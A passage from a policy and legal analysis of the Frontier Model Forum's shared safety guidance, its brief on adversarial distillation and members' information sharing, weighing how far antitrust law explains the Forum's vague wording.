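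The dual-use documents come close to a joint decision about which questions members' products will answer. They are easiest to defend if each company remains free to depart from them. The Forum hoped to publish more about them later in 2026, but it also plans to share privately some tools and resources that are too sensitive to publish. If these include definitions, members could be following interpretations that no outsider can examine, and a court would find it harder to distinguish a safety practice from a restraint on competition.

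Limiting the agreement to members creates a different legal risk. If six companies know of a jailbreak that also works on a smaller rival's model and don't tell the rival, they leave a competitor exposed. The Forum's plan to try sharing such information with other frontier developers would reduce that risk and make those developers' models safer.

### The distillation brief

On 23 February 2026, one week after that progress update, the Forum published a brief on distillation, a subject where safety and competition are unusually hard to separate. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model acquires the original's abilities at much lower cost. The new model may not acquire the original's safeguards, which is the safety problem, and it may also be a cheaper rival, which is a commercial problem for the Forum's members.

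The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation takes place within a company or under a permissive licence for an open-source model. Adversarial distillation "often" involves covert or indirect access and "often" breaks the developer's terms of use. Neither description clearly covers a university laboratory that openly pays for a closed model and, without permission but also without harmful intent, trains a small research model on its answers.

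Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that distillation by researchers is largely seen as legitimate if they aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. On that view, competition is part of what makes distillation improper. The Forum's brief emphasizes malicious actors and missing safeguards, but it also relies on terms of use, which each developer writes. A developer that banned all training on its outputs could therefore make more of its customers look like adversaries.

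If all six members agreed to cut off any customer they regarded as an adversarial distiller, a start-up that lost access to all their models could call this a boycott by its competitors, and courts have condemned some boycotts outright. The members would answer that they were only enforcing their contracts, but each of them could do that without an agreement.

The brief doesn't propose anything close to such an agreement. The Forum says it wants to "raise awareness" and help develop "shared norms around responsible model use". The brief names no company, gives no test for deciding when a customer's use becomes unacceptable, and doesn't ask members to block anyone. It warns that people also use every listed method for harmless purposes.

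FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that some members went further six weeks later. On 6 April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked espionage through the Forum. They planned to detect and publicly report attempts to steal their proprietary information. Sharing this information is safer than a joint boycott as long as each company decides for itself what to do with it. But publicly accusing a rival developer carries some of the same risk as rating its safeguards, especially if the accusation is wrong.

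Legal caution may explain the brief's mild wording, but the evidence for this inference is thin. The Forum also used tentative wording in briefs that did not restrain trade, including its early ones on testing. The firmer multilingual brief fits the theory better, because testing a model in more languages takes nothing away from customers or competitors.

Caution about antitrust law should affect some readings more than others. It gives a lawyer good reason to strike out a joint duty to withhold a model, which could explain why the Forum wrote of "appropriate action such as restricting" deployment where the Seoul text has an outright ban. A lawyer has less reason to object to a suggested figure for "meaningful" help to a novice, provided that each company decides what to do when its model reaches it, and hardly any reason to object to requiring developers to say how long they studied their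 test results. The Forum's texts contain none of these, so antitrust law can account for only part of their vagueness.

The members could find out how much antitrust law constrains them by drafting one stricter reading, such as a minimum test that every safeguard must pass, and asking the Justice Department for a business review letter. They could then credibly cite the law as the reason for vaguer wording only if the department objected.
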